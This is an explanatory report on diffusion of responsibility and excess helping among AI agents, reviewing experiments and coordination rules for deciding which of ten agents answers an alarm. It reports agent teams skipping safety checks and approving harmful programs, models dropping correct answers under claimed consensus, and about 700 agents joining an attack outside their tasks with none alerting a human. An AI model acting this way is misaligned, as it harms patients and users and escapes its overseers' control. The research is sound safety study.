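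People also make mistakes when reasoning about what others know. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, found that people correctly treat public events as creating common knowledge, but sometimes infer common knowledge where there is none or confuse who knows what. If A and B each wrongly think the other believes no one else noticed the alarm, both will hold back, each expecting the other to act.

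A simpler approach is to tell everyone about the problem and ask one of them by name. Patrick Markey tested this in a study of 400 internet chat groups with about 4,800 participants, published in 2000. When a request for help was addressed to nobody in particular, larger groups took longer to respond. Help came faster when the request named one of the participants, and group size then made almost no difference.

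Naming someone weakens two of the reasons for holding back. The person named can no longer assume that the request is meant for someone else, and the request itself makes the need clearer. Naming someone also resembles choosing a designated agent, since the others can see who is supposed to act. But Markey's request was minor, and the study measured how long an answer took. It is not evidence that the others would have stepped in promptly, as a standby duty requires, if the named person had been away from the keyboard.

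### Sharing a task with a virtual agent

People may also respond differently when software could do the job for them. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) had online participants press a key to stop a growing circle. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if nobody stopped it before it turned red. They played some rounds alone and others with "Bobby", a smiling cartoon face they believed was an artificial partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that acted in 30% of rounds, and only once the circle was large.

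After each round, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. In the first experiment, counting only rounds in which the participant had stopped the circle, the average was 69 when they worked alone and 63 when Bobby could act. In the second, it fell from 72 to 62. When Bobby watched but could not act, the average was 70, not significantly different from working alone. As with the children and the paper towels, the effect depended on whether the other party could do the job.

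A less direct measure showed the opposite. People tend to perceive their own action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are, and some psychologists take this as a sign that people unconsciously feel they caused the effect. The gap seemed shorter to participants when Bobby could act. Le and colleagues suggest that people who could have left the task to a partner may unconsciously feel more strongly that they chose to act. They acknowledge a dispute over whether this measure has much to do with intention.

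Dolan (2026) notes in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* that the studies did not compare Bobby with a human partner. Earlier experiments in a thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, did make that comparison. People reported less control when working with a partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

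The care home's human staff might therefore feel less responsible for an alarm if they knew that ten agents could respond to it. It is less clear whether they would also respond less often. Participants in the first experiment stopped the circle in 82% of rounds when alone and 68% when with Bobby, but Bobby stopped some of the circles before they could. Leaving a circle to a partner was also reasonable, since nobody was in danger and the worst outcome was losing points.

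## Do AI agents leave shared duties undone, or crowd onto them?

Few experiments have given several AI agents the same chance to help and counted how many took it. Most researchers have either assigned each agent part of a team's job or watched one agent at a time decide what to do, as Shi and colleagues did with the volunteer's dilemma. The team experiments are better evidence of neglect because they show whether any agent did a task that all of them could have done. Most of the evidence of excessive help comes from single agents, so estimating what a group of ten would do requires some calculation and caution.

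### Teams that leave the safety check to someone else

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of language-model agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In 10 tasks, the agents wrote consulting proposals for clients whose aims invited misconduct, such as a bank that wanted to earn more from its loans. In the other two, they wrote software. On average, teams running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better than a single copy of the model on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more of the consulting jobs, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores.

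The transcripts suggest that this happened because a manager agent split up the job, and any constraint it left out of the subtasks tended to disappear. An agent told to search the web or project revenues did that and nothing else. Some agents did raise ethical concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had built a more balanced system itself. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer can make agents less careful, because each assumes someone else is responsible for ethics.

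The gap depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and one software task, but not on the other software task. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, though one scored badly on ethics even when working alone and the other struggled to work in a team at all.

*Aligning AI Teams* examines the two software tasks more closely, using five Claude models. In the standard team, one project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running the same model. The researchers compared the team's product with that of a single agent running the same model, typically with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

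For the first task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget would pay for treating only 14. A program's safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases it caught.

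All nine agents shared the duty to check the finished program. Any of them could run it on the patient records, and one run would be enough to reveal that it was sending sick people home. Any of the eight coders could then change the code.

The second task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The recommendations were supposed to attract many views and avoid misinformation, but the false articles tended to get the most views. The safety score was the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

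The table shows how many points lower the standard team's average safety score was than the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis task | Recommender task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, doesn't show how well it will work in a team on another task.

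### How much of the gap comes from nobody checking?

To find out what had gone wrong in the sepsis runs, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had found that it was harming patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Sonnet had to support each finding with a quotation. With Mythos Preview, teams tested less often than single agents, found the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did find it.

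The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much of the gap these lapses explain. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference shrinks to 18 points when comparing runs that were alike in whether anyone tested. Matching the runs on whether anyone discovered harm as well reduces it to 17 points, and adding whether anyone attempted a fix reduces it to 4. Before rounding, the difference falls from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap.

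Most of the reduction comes from the last step, so a team can fail even after an agent has noticed the problem. The transcripts were checked for agents that said somebody else should fix the program, argued that the harm didn't need fixing, or saw the harm and said nothing.

The 84% is weaker evidence than the gap. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, but not the testing and fixing, so the runs that included testing and fixing may have differed in other ways. Sonnet also had the outcome of each run, which may have influenced how it read the transcripts despite instructions not to reason backwards from the result.

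On the recommender task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. Teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs there, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the gap on the sepsis task well, but most of the gap on the recommender task must have some other cause.

### Putting one agent in charge, or all of them

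*Aligning AI Teams* includes two remedies for an owner who wants somebody to make the check, which are to tell every agent that it is responsible or to put one agent in charge. In one arrangement, the researchers told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem anywhere in the code. In another, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead. The lead had to make sure the finished system was safe, and was allowed to change any file.

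On the sepsis task, the gap remained when every coder was responsible, when coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, and when agents reviewed one another's work, even if the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Appointing a safety lead worked for three of the five models but gave uneven results for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The most reliable remedy was to appoint a lead and also have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work.

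The next table shows how many points each arrangement added to the standard team's safety score, averaged across the models. It includes the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | Recommender task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Written specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
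| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The experiment doesn't show why one responsible agent did better than eight. One possible reason is that when all eight coders have the same instruction, each might expect another to run the test. Timing may also matter, because a coder that finishes early has no complete program to test, whereas a safety lead has a reason to come back once the other parts are ready. Requiring coders to report concerns has a more obvious weakness, since it achieves nothing until somebody finds a problem, and standard teams found one in only about a quarter of the sepsis runs.

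The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit on the sepsis task, but only 6% of the specification's. The researchers infer that the specification made the coders' own decisions more cautious. The difference would help explain why the lead alone did so little on the recommender task. If a lack of checking was not the main problem there, appointing someone to check could not have solved it.

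The same two remedies worked on consulting proposals by Opus 4.1. An ethics lead with authority over the team, but outside its normal chain of command, raised the ethics score above a single agent's. Adding a written specification raised it further. The researchers did not report a version of this task in which every agent was responsible for ethics, so the comparison between one responsible agent and many comes only from the software tasks.

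A higher safety score is not always better. The researchers used the single agent's judgement as their standard, and the combined remedy scored almost 8 points above it on the sepsis task. Catching more cases generally meant treating more people, at greater expense. In the care home, by contrast, once a team makes sure that one agent calls, more caution adds no benefit.

All the models in this study were Claude models, and Shen and colleagues' results with OpenAI models give reason to doubt that every developer's models would behave the same way. Each coder also had an assigned part, so it was less free to step in than a bystander would be. Owners usually want an agent to stay within its part, since one that rewrote its colleagues' files whenever it disagreed with them would disrupt their work. Nobody has divided responsibility for the care-home alarm among the ten agents, so none of them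 could dismiss the call as another agent's job, though some might think it lay outside their owners' instructions.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of having colleagues from the effect of having a narrow task, because one agent had a whole job while nine agents divided one. It doesn't show that neglect grows with each extra agent, either. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving each of nine agents the whole job and seeing whether any of them ran the test.

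### When checking is costly

An agent may also neglect a check because checking takes effort and benefits somebody else. Economists call this moral hazard when others also can't easily observe the effort. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game around this problem. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only one other agent can find out which, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up a reward for its own work. It can then post an anonymous warning.

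In the main version, two agents play, and each gets 0.35 for doing its own work. If both check for each other, pass on the warning and choose correctly, each gets 0.65 minus the fee. Checking is therefore better for the pair when the fee is below 0.30.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved roughly in line with this calculation, checking 99% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 checked only 6% of the time at a fee of 0.15. This was neglect, because each agent would have received 0.50 instead of 0.35 if both had checked.

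Malenfant also varied how much of the team's reward went to the agent that had to decide whether to check. Scripted partners guaranteed that the team would succeed if it checked and fail if it didn't. Let α be the agent's share of the team's reward, which totalled 1, and k the fee. Checking pays for the agent only if

α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, for example, an agent needs more than 45% of the team's reward to gain by checking. Sol never checked when its share was just below the threshold and always checked when it was just above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as consistent, checking in none of 405 decisions just below the threshold and 404 of 405 just above it. But Fable 5 checked in 98% of cases where checking would leave it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46%, although both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged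 the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

Fable 5 thus skipped cheap checks in one version of the game and made unprofitable ones in the other. A model's behaviour in one game is evidently a poor guide to how willing it is to help in general.

Exactly one agent could help in each case, so none of these cases shows diffusion of responsibility. They are more relevant to the standby duty. A standby agent in the care home would have to use time and computing power to confirm that the nurse had received the call, and nobody might notice if it didn't. A model like Sol may well skip the check if its owner rewards it only for finishing other work quickly.

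Helping can also take attention away from others who need it. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude Opus 4.8 monitor conversations in which one AI agent was insulting another. In three of the six conversations, Opus's decision to intervene depended heavily on how many other conversations would go unreviewed as a result. It always intervened when that number was at most one, but did so 48% of the time when it was 30 and 18% when it was 200. In the other three, it intervened at least 80% of the time at every number tested. Holding back to review 200 other conversations looks more like sensible triage than neglect, and again only one agent was in a position to act.

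### Giving in to a claimed consensus

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether a model gives up a correct answer when others appear to agree on a wrong one, not whether agents leave a shared duty undone, as the title might suggest. They gave one model at a time a problem, along with an answer that up to five simulated AI peers had supposedly agreed on. That answer was always wrong.

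With two peers, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 43% on one set of problems and from 98% to 9% on another. In one condition, its written reasoning was valid 68% of the time but its final answer was right only 23% of the time, so it often reasoned its way to the right answer and then gave a different one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy did not fall with any number of peers.

Nobody in these experiments needed help, and if a model didn't do the work, no one else would. Unlike the subjects of the seizure experiment, the models also saw what the others had supposedly concluded. Shehata and Li acknowledge that their measure of social pressure combines diffusion of responsibility with conformity to a majority. They could have isolated diffusion by telling the model that other agents were available without giving it those agents' answer.

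The results are more relevant to the kind of failure seen in the smoke experiment. If nine agents had recorded the care-home alarm as false, a model like GPT-5.4 might accept their judgment even when its own reasoning pointed to an emergency. Shehata and Li found that peers from the model's own family lowered accuracy more than a mixed group did, which is another reason not to rely on ten copies to correct one another.

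### Helping before it is needed

In other experiments, models have helped too readily. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), one language model acted as a teacher and watched a weaker model, the student, work through a problem. The student's reasoning appeared 50 characters at a time, and after each piece the teacher could wait or use its one chance to step in with a message.

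Four models took the teacher's role on 1,500 problems in mathematics, computer code and brain teasers. They stepped in 90% of the time, after seeing an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved unaided. When a teacher stepped in, it turned a wrong answer into a right one 25.5% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 5.4% of the time.

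Human teachers stepped in less often than the models and waited longer before doing so. On 30 of the brain teasers, people intervened 74% of the time and the models 94%. People typically waited until they had seen about three quarters of the reasoning, whereas the models acted after about a quarter. Changing the models' instructions, for example by telling them to intervene only if truly necessary, made little difference.

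Better information made a much bigger difference. When the models were shown the student's whole attempt and whether the answer was right, they stepped in only 54% of the time, and less than 3% of the time when the student had succeeded. So the models apparently helped when it wasn't yet clear how the student was doing, but rarely when the student was known to be doing well.

This habit is reasonable for a single agent watching an alarm, because a missed call is worse than an unnecessary one, but it works badly when ten agents watch the same alarm. If each called 90% of the time, the nurse would get nine calls on average. The findings also suggest fixing this by making it obvious when help has arrived. But Teo and colleagues studied one helper and a simulated student, and did not test whether a model holds back after seeing another agent step in.

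### Contributing after the outcome is settled

Two models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B, kept contributing needlessly. They played a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, the players may lose everything they have kept. Once the pool reaches 120, further contributions are wasted.

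In one condition, a single model played with five scripted partners who each contributed 4 units every round, enough to reach the target by the end of the sixth round without the model's help. After the target was reached, Grok 4.20 contributed another 16 units per game on average and Qwen3-235B another 8, while the other three models contributed about 1 unit or less. The prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total, so some of this waste may have come from arithmetic errors rather than a tendency to keep helping.

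Groups made up of copies of one model also gave more than they needed to. In games with six copies of Grok, each player gave about 35 of its 40 units, although 20 each would have been enough. Every group reached the target, so a test that measured only success would not have shown the excess.

In groups, Qwen had the opposite problem and usually stopped contributing before the target was reached, instead of continuing after it was met. Its copies usually contributed 2 units each for nine rounds, which brought the pool to about 108. Almost all of them then contributed nothing in the last round, when one more contribution from each would have reached the target. Only 2% of these groups reached it. Qwen stopped in the last round about as often when its contribution was needed as when it wasn't, so it seems to have based its decision on the round number instead of the amount in the pool.

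Clearer instructions reduced some unnecessary contributions. When there was no risk to guard against, most models still paid into the pool, which could only make them poorer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 18 units under neutral wording, but 0.3 when the prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered. Grok's contribution fell only from 40 units to 37. A comparable but untested instruction for the care home would be that only the resident and the nurse's time matter, and that a second call helps neither.

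### Offers of help that nobody asked for

An agent busy with its own work may also see another agent struggling. Cassel and colleagues created this situation on a fictional forum for AI coding agents, where one agent posted about its struggle with a very hard mathematical proof. A second agent had its own programming task and a fixed deadline. Nobody told it about the first agent or asked it to help, so it could learn of the problem only by reading the forum.

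Each of five models played the second agent 100 times. The first column of figures in the table gives the share of sessions in which the model offered to help with the proof. The other columns show what would happen if ten agents each offered independently at that rate.

| Model | One agent offers help | At least one of ten offers | Two or more of ten offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 97% | 83% |
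| Kimi K3 | 12% | 72% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3% | 26% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3% | 26% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even when each agent usually fails to help, a group of them can make more offers than needed. Gemini ignored the problem or offered no help in most sessions, yet ten agents like it would usually make two or more offers. Ten agents like Opus would make no offer to the struggling agent about three quarters of the time. Grok made no offers, but this is weak evidence about its willingness to help, because it spent most of its sessions posting repetitive status messages and hardly engaged with anyone.

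These group figures are illustrations, because agents on a real forum might see an earlier offer and hold back, and copies of one model may not decide independently. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify or reverse individual models' preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also describes a lot of uncertainty about how agents will interact at scale.

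The wording of a request can affect how often a model helps by more than its average rate suggests. In a separate test, Cassel and colleagues told Opus that it had about 12 minutes left, just enough to finish its own task, and showed it one message from an agent working on the proof. Opus could reply or keep working. It replied in 1 of 150 cases when the message expressed moderate frustration ("it's just not clicking"), and in 142 of 150 when the agent said it had been stuck for hours and was starting to doubt it could finish.

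Such an abrupt change is dangerous in a group of copies. If ten copies of Opus read the first message, probably none would reply, and if they read the second, nine or ten would. Rewording the message would take the group from no replies to too many, without producing the single reply needed. A care home with this problem would need something to distinguish one agent from the rest, because making its alarms sound more urgent would not be enough alone.

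Sending many messages does not make up for the lack of a clear one. When Grok was struggling with the proof and another model could help, Grok posted 6,730 messages over 80 sessions but received comfort or praise in only one session. According to a summary of its reasoning in one session, Gemini considered the updates disruptive and proposed reporting them to a human operator. Agents could likewise come to ignore an alarm that repeats too often.

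### Hundreds of agents joining in

People sent the duplicate bug reports that overwhelmed the Linux kernel's maintainers, but in another public case the agents themselves did the crowding. Cassel and colleagues report that about 700 agents joined an attack outside their assigned work in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and found that agents had joined from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some risked their own task scores to test techniques that would benefit the others.

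Commentators disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to altruism. Others think the agents acted as though they had committed in advance to a common effort, or that they had learned to behave this way when trained in groups. Cassel and colleagues say the agents may have regarded the group as a single self. Whatever the reason, the incident is evidence that many agents can join in with one another without any of their owners wanting them to.

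The attack created a shared duty to alert a human. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm. A single report might have been enough, and any of the 700 agents that had a way to reach a person could have made it. The attack itself was not a case of too many rescuers, because nobody needed rescuing and no agent should have attacked.

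## Can identical agents divide the work without communicating?

Suppose the ten agents watching the alarm are copies of one model, with the same instructions and information and no randomness in how they answer. Whatever rule they follow, either all ten call the nurse or none does, because the same computation on the same input always gives the same result.

Even exchanging messages would not help such agents. In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical processors in a ring cannot reliably choose a leader if they all run the same program without randomness. Itai and Rodeh outline her argument for a ring of four in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Processors on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so if one becomes the leader, the one opposite does too. Either the ring gets two leaders or the program never finishes. *Leader Election*,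 a set of lecture notes, proves a similar result that holds even when the program is given the number of processors. In each round, all the processors start in the same state, send and receive the same messages, and do the same calculation, so they also end in the same state.

Real copies of a model are rarely this similar. To divide the work, they can use either randomness or some difference between them.

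### Acting with probability 1/n

In Hofstadter's (1985) Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire tells twenty people that if exactly one of them sends a telegram by noon the next day, the sender will receive a billion dollars. If nobody sends one, or if more than one person does, nobody gets anything. The twenty people may not communicate with each other.

Hofstadter imagined the players as perfect reasoners who know that the others are perfect reasoners too. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 in different towns both get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, all twenty players reach the same decision about whether to send a telegram, so either everyone sends one or nobody does, and nobody wins in either case. Real people are less uniform. When Hofstadter put a prisoner's dilemma to twenty people, 14 defected and six cooperated. Copies of a language model are often closer to Hofstadter's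 ideal.

Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a die and send a telegram only if a particular number comes up. To find the best odds, let each of n agents act with probability p, independently of the others. Any of the n agents could be the one that acts, and the other n − 1 must hold back, so the chance that exactly one acts is

n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

If each of n agents acts independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one acts is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Its derivative with respect to p is n(1 − p)^(n−2) × (1 − np), which is positive when p is below 1/n and negative when p is above 1/n. The chance is therefore highest at p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

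Ten agents should therefore each act with probability 1/10. Exactly one then acts 39% of the time, none acts 35% of the time, and several act 26% of the time. With two agents, the chance of exactly one acting is 50%. That chance falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the group grows.

This rule suits the Platonia dilemma, where sending a second telegram is as bad as sending none. It suits the alarm less well, because making no call is worse than making an extra one. The expected total is 5.5 if each agent calls with probability 1/10, compared with 6.97 at the probability of 0.23 worked out earlier.

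The rule also requires the agents to know how many of them there are. If ten agents each believe there are five, each calls with probability 1/5, and there is a 62% chance that two or more call. If they believe there are twenty, there is a 60% chance that nobody calls. Identical agents may be unable to correct such a mistake. Itai and Rodeh prove that identical processors in a ring can work out their number with certainty only if they already know it to within a factor of two.

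Hofstadter also argues that a player whose die says "no" shouldn't send a telegram anyway. Sending one seems to lose nothing, since holding back can't win the prize, but the other players whose dice said "no" could reason the same way, and then nearly everyone would send one. A player who ignores the die when it gives an unwelcome answer never really decided to follow it. For people who doubt their willpower, Hofstadter imagines a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result. An owner could similarly have ordinary software make the draw, so that the model can't reconsider the result. If an agent later sees that nobody has called, however, its standby duty requires it to act.

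If the agents can see how many of them came forward, they can repeat the draw until only one does. In a procedure by Itai and Rodeh, only those that came forward take part in the next round, and if nobody did, the same agents draw again. On average, this takes about 2.4 rounds in a large group and fewer than three in a group of any size. But the agents have to exchange messages in every round, and they have to wait until the draw has picked one of them before anyone makes the call.

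### Predicting a copy of oneself

Identical agents can't divide the work by predicting what the others will do and then doing something different. They all make the same prediction and respond to it in the same way, so acting on the prediction makes it wrong.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested this with two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B. The agents had ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. At each step, both chose a target simultaneously, without communicating. In one setting, an agent could take a target only if the other chose a different one. In another, both had to choose the same target. A third setting mixed the two rules.

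Randomness alone has a strict limit here. If two agents choose among K targets with the same probabilities, they are least likely to collide when every target is equally likely, and even then they collide with probability 1/K. With eight targets, they choose differently at most 7/8 of the time. To finish in four steps, the fewest possible, they must choose differently with eight, six, four and then two targets left. The chance of that is at most

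7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27

No choice of model or prompt can get around this limit as long as the two agents choose independently with the same probabilities.

When the agents tried to predict each other's choices, they were right more than 90% of the time when they had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones. Seeing each other's past choices didn't improve their accuracy when they had to choose different balls. Trying to predict still raised the success rate in that setting from 41% to 73%, since two agents with wrong predictions may still happen to choose different balls.

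Yuan and colleagues propose assigning each agent a role, Leader or Follower, in its prompt instead of relying on prediction. The agent works out from the scene whether each target needs one agent or both, puts the targets in order, and takes its role's share. For example, the Leader might take the first ball and the Follower the second. Across the three settings, this raised the success rate from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%.

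The next table shows how often agents using this method succeeded at choosing different targets, depending on what distinguished them. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| What distinguished the agents | No randomness (temperature 0) | High randomness (temperature 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| The names "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| The labels "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% |

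Labels that made the agents slightly different helped far more than a lot of randomness did, but only when the agents had a method for using them. At temperature 0, agents with labels but no method never finished.

The success rates are higher than they would be with a single try, because the agents could see when they had collided and try again. Agents that all receive an alarm at once may get only one try. Even with the new method, about 15% of steps achieved nothing when the agents had to choose different targets. Yuan and colleagues found that the method stayed nearly perfect with teams of up to five, but they did not test it on ten agents taking separate targets.

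### Do models find a way to differ on their own?

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in single-round games without communication. They told each model only that the other players were running the same model. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy.

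Most models did well in two-player games that rewarded making the same choice. Games that rewarded making different choices were the hardest, and several open models scored below −0.5 on them, close to the worst possible result. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did far better overall, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that rewarded different choices. Two copies choosing with the same probabilities could not do so well, so something must have distinguished them. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and the model may have used those labels.

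Teams of four to six agents did worse. In games with two possible actions, eight of the eleven open models scored below the equilibrium in three of the six types of game. One of these types is very like a shared duty, since the greatest effort by any one agent can help everyone, while each agent bears the burden of its own effort. Only a small version of Gemma 4 did as well as the equilibrium in that type. With three possible actions, nearly all the scores were negative. The open models had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers left the two stronger models out of the team games because of the expense. The results therefore don't show how the best models would do in a group of ten.

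Agents with several tries may find a remedy on their own. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) placed 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring and had each try to choose a different colour from its neighbours, with only two colours available. With an odd number of agents, at least one pair of neighbours must match. If all the agents start with the same colour and switch whenever they match a neighbour, they all switch together for ever.

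Agents running OpenAI's o3 escaped this loop. They kept private notes, and after a few rounds some wrote that they should wait a turn to see whether their neighbours would solve the problem. Waiting helped only because some agents waited while others switched. GPT-4.1 Nano, a much smaller model, made almost no progress. A simple program that changed its colour with probability 0.3 each round got closer to the best result than o3, though it was more likely to disrupt a good arrangement after reaching one.

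In a brief test with three agents, GPT-5.1 found a better rule, in which the agent with the smallest identifier switches and the others stay put. All of these models are now old, so newer ones may find such rules sooner. But a rule found only after several failed rounds comes too late for the resident, so the care home would do better to give the agents one beforehand.

### A public order

The care home could publish a list of the ten agents and tell the first one to call whenever there is an alarm. If the agents are identical, the list has to come from outside the group. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) point out in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* that agreeing on who goes first is the same problem as agreeing on who should act.

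The list, the rule and the fact that all ten agents have received the alarm should be common knowledge. Suppose agent 1 suspects that agent 2 has an old list with agent 2 in first place. Agent 1 might then hold back to avoid a duplicate call. If agent 2 actually has the right list, it holds back too, so no one calls. Common knowledge removes such doubts, as does a firm instruction to follow the published list without guessing what the others believe.

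Real differences between the lists are more serious. If agent 1 has gone offline and agent 2 hasn't heard, agent 2 keeps waiting for agent 1 while the agents that know expect agent 2 to call, so nobody calls. If a new agent joins at the top of the list and agent 1 hasn't heard, both call. A fixed order also gives every job to the same agent.

### Computing the helper from identifiers

The agents can share the work without sending messages by each using the incident number to calculate who should call, since they all get the same answer. Suppose the agents are numbered from 1 to 10, and the alarm is incident 4827. Each agent divides 4827 by 10 and gets a remainder of 7, so agent 7 calls. Agent 8 calls for incident 4828, and agent 10 calls when the remainder is 0.

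Suppose agent 2's owner disconnects it, and only some of the others find out. An agent with the new list divides 4827 by 9 and gets a remainder of 3. The third agent on that list is agent 4, because agent 2 is missing. The number of calls depends on which list agents 4 and 7 have.

| | Agent 4 has the old list | Agent 4 has the new list |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 7 has the old list** | 1 call, from agent 7 | 2 calls |
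| **Agent 7 has the new list** | No calls | 1 call, from agent 4 |

So if an agent leaves, even one that was never going to call, it can happen that no one calls or more than one agent does. With this rule, going from ten agents to nine changes which agent should call in 90% of alarms.

A better rule gives each agent a score for each incident and has the agent with the highest score call. In a toy example, the agents multiply the incident number by each agent's number and keep the last two digits. For incident 4827, agent 7 scores 89 and agent 3 comes second with 81. If agent 2 leaves, these scores stay the same, so agent 7 calls whether or not its list still includes agent 2. A real system would calculate the scores with a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is the same for everyone who calculates it from the same input. When one of ten agents leaves, the choice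 changes in only about 10% of alarms, those in which the missing agent had the highest score.

In those cases, this rule can still lead to no call or a duplicate call if the agents disagree about who is present. If agent 7 has left and agent 3 hasn't heard, agent 3 waits for it and nobody calls. If a new agent 11 has joined, it calls because its score for this incident is 97, but agent 7 also calls if it doesn't know about agent 11.

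The care home could avoid most of these failures by including the list of recipients in the alarm, so that every recipient gets the same list. It would also have to give each emergency only one incident number, since two records of the same fall could produce two helpers. The list still wouldn't show which recipients were working.

A shared record number is useful only when the agents combine it with something that differs between them. Ordinary code should do this calculation. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, where the models had no such rule, the number influenced all of them in the same direction.

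### A shared random signal

The care home could instead draw a random number from 1 to 10 for each alarm and show it to every agent. The agent with that number calls, so exactly one agent calls every time. If each agent drew its own number in private, each would call with probability 1/10, as under the earlier rule, and exactly one would call 39% of the time.

Even an agent that wanted to avoid the effort of calling would have reason to follow the draw, because one agent calling while the other nine don't is an equilibrium whichever agent is picked. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which players receive recommendations that depend on a common random event and none gains by departing from its own recommendation while the others follow theirs. Sinishaw and colleagues note that this can give players higher joint payoffs than choosing at random independently. In the alarm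 example, the total payoff rises from 6.97 to 9.

All the agents must see the same draw and use the same numbering. Suppose agent 2 leaves, the agents after it move up a place so that agent 8 becomes number 7, and the draw is 7. If agent 8 knows about the change but agent 7 doesn't, both call. If only agent 7 knows, neither calls. Permanent numbers would prevent this, but a draw of 7 would then produce no call if agent 7 had left.

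A public draw is harder to manipulate than a rule based on identifiers, because an owner can't choose an identifier that will rarely win. Somebody has to make the draw and send it out, but the agents can do this themselves if each can message all the others. In Patil and colleagues' system, every agent broadcasts a random number, and the numbers put the agents in order. In a game that two players win only by choosing different actions, agents trained this way always succeeded. Agents without the random ranking succeeded about half the time, no better than chance.

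The randomness helped because the agents used it to form a ranking. In a simulated battle game, agents that used unstructured randomness instead of the ranking won no battles. An agent that misses a broadcast can also get the order wrong, as it could with an out-of-date list.

### Waiting a random time

Finally, each agent could wait a random time and then call only if no other agent has called yet. The agents do not message one another, but each must be able to see quickly that a call has been made. Unlike the players in the earlier waiting game, these agents need to wait only long enough to notice one another's calls.

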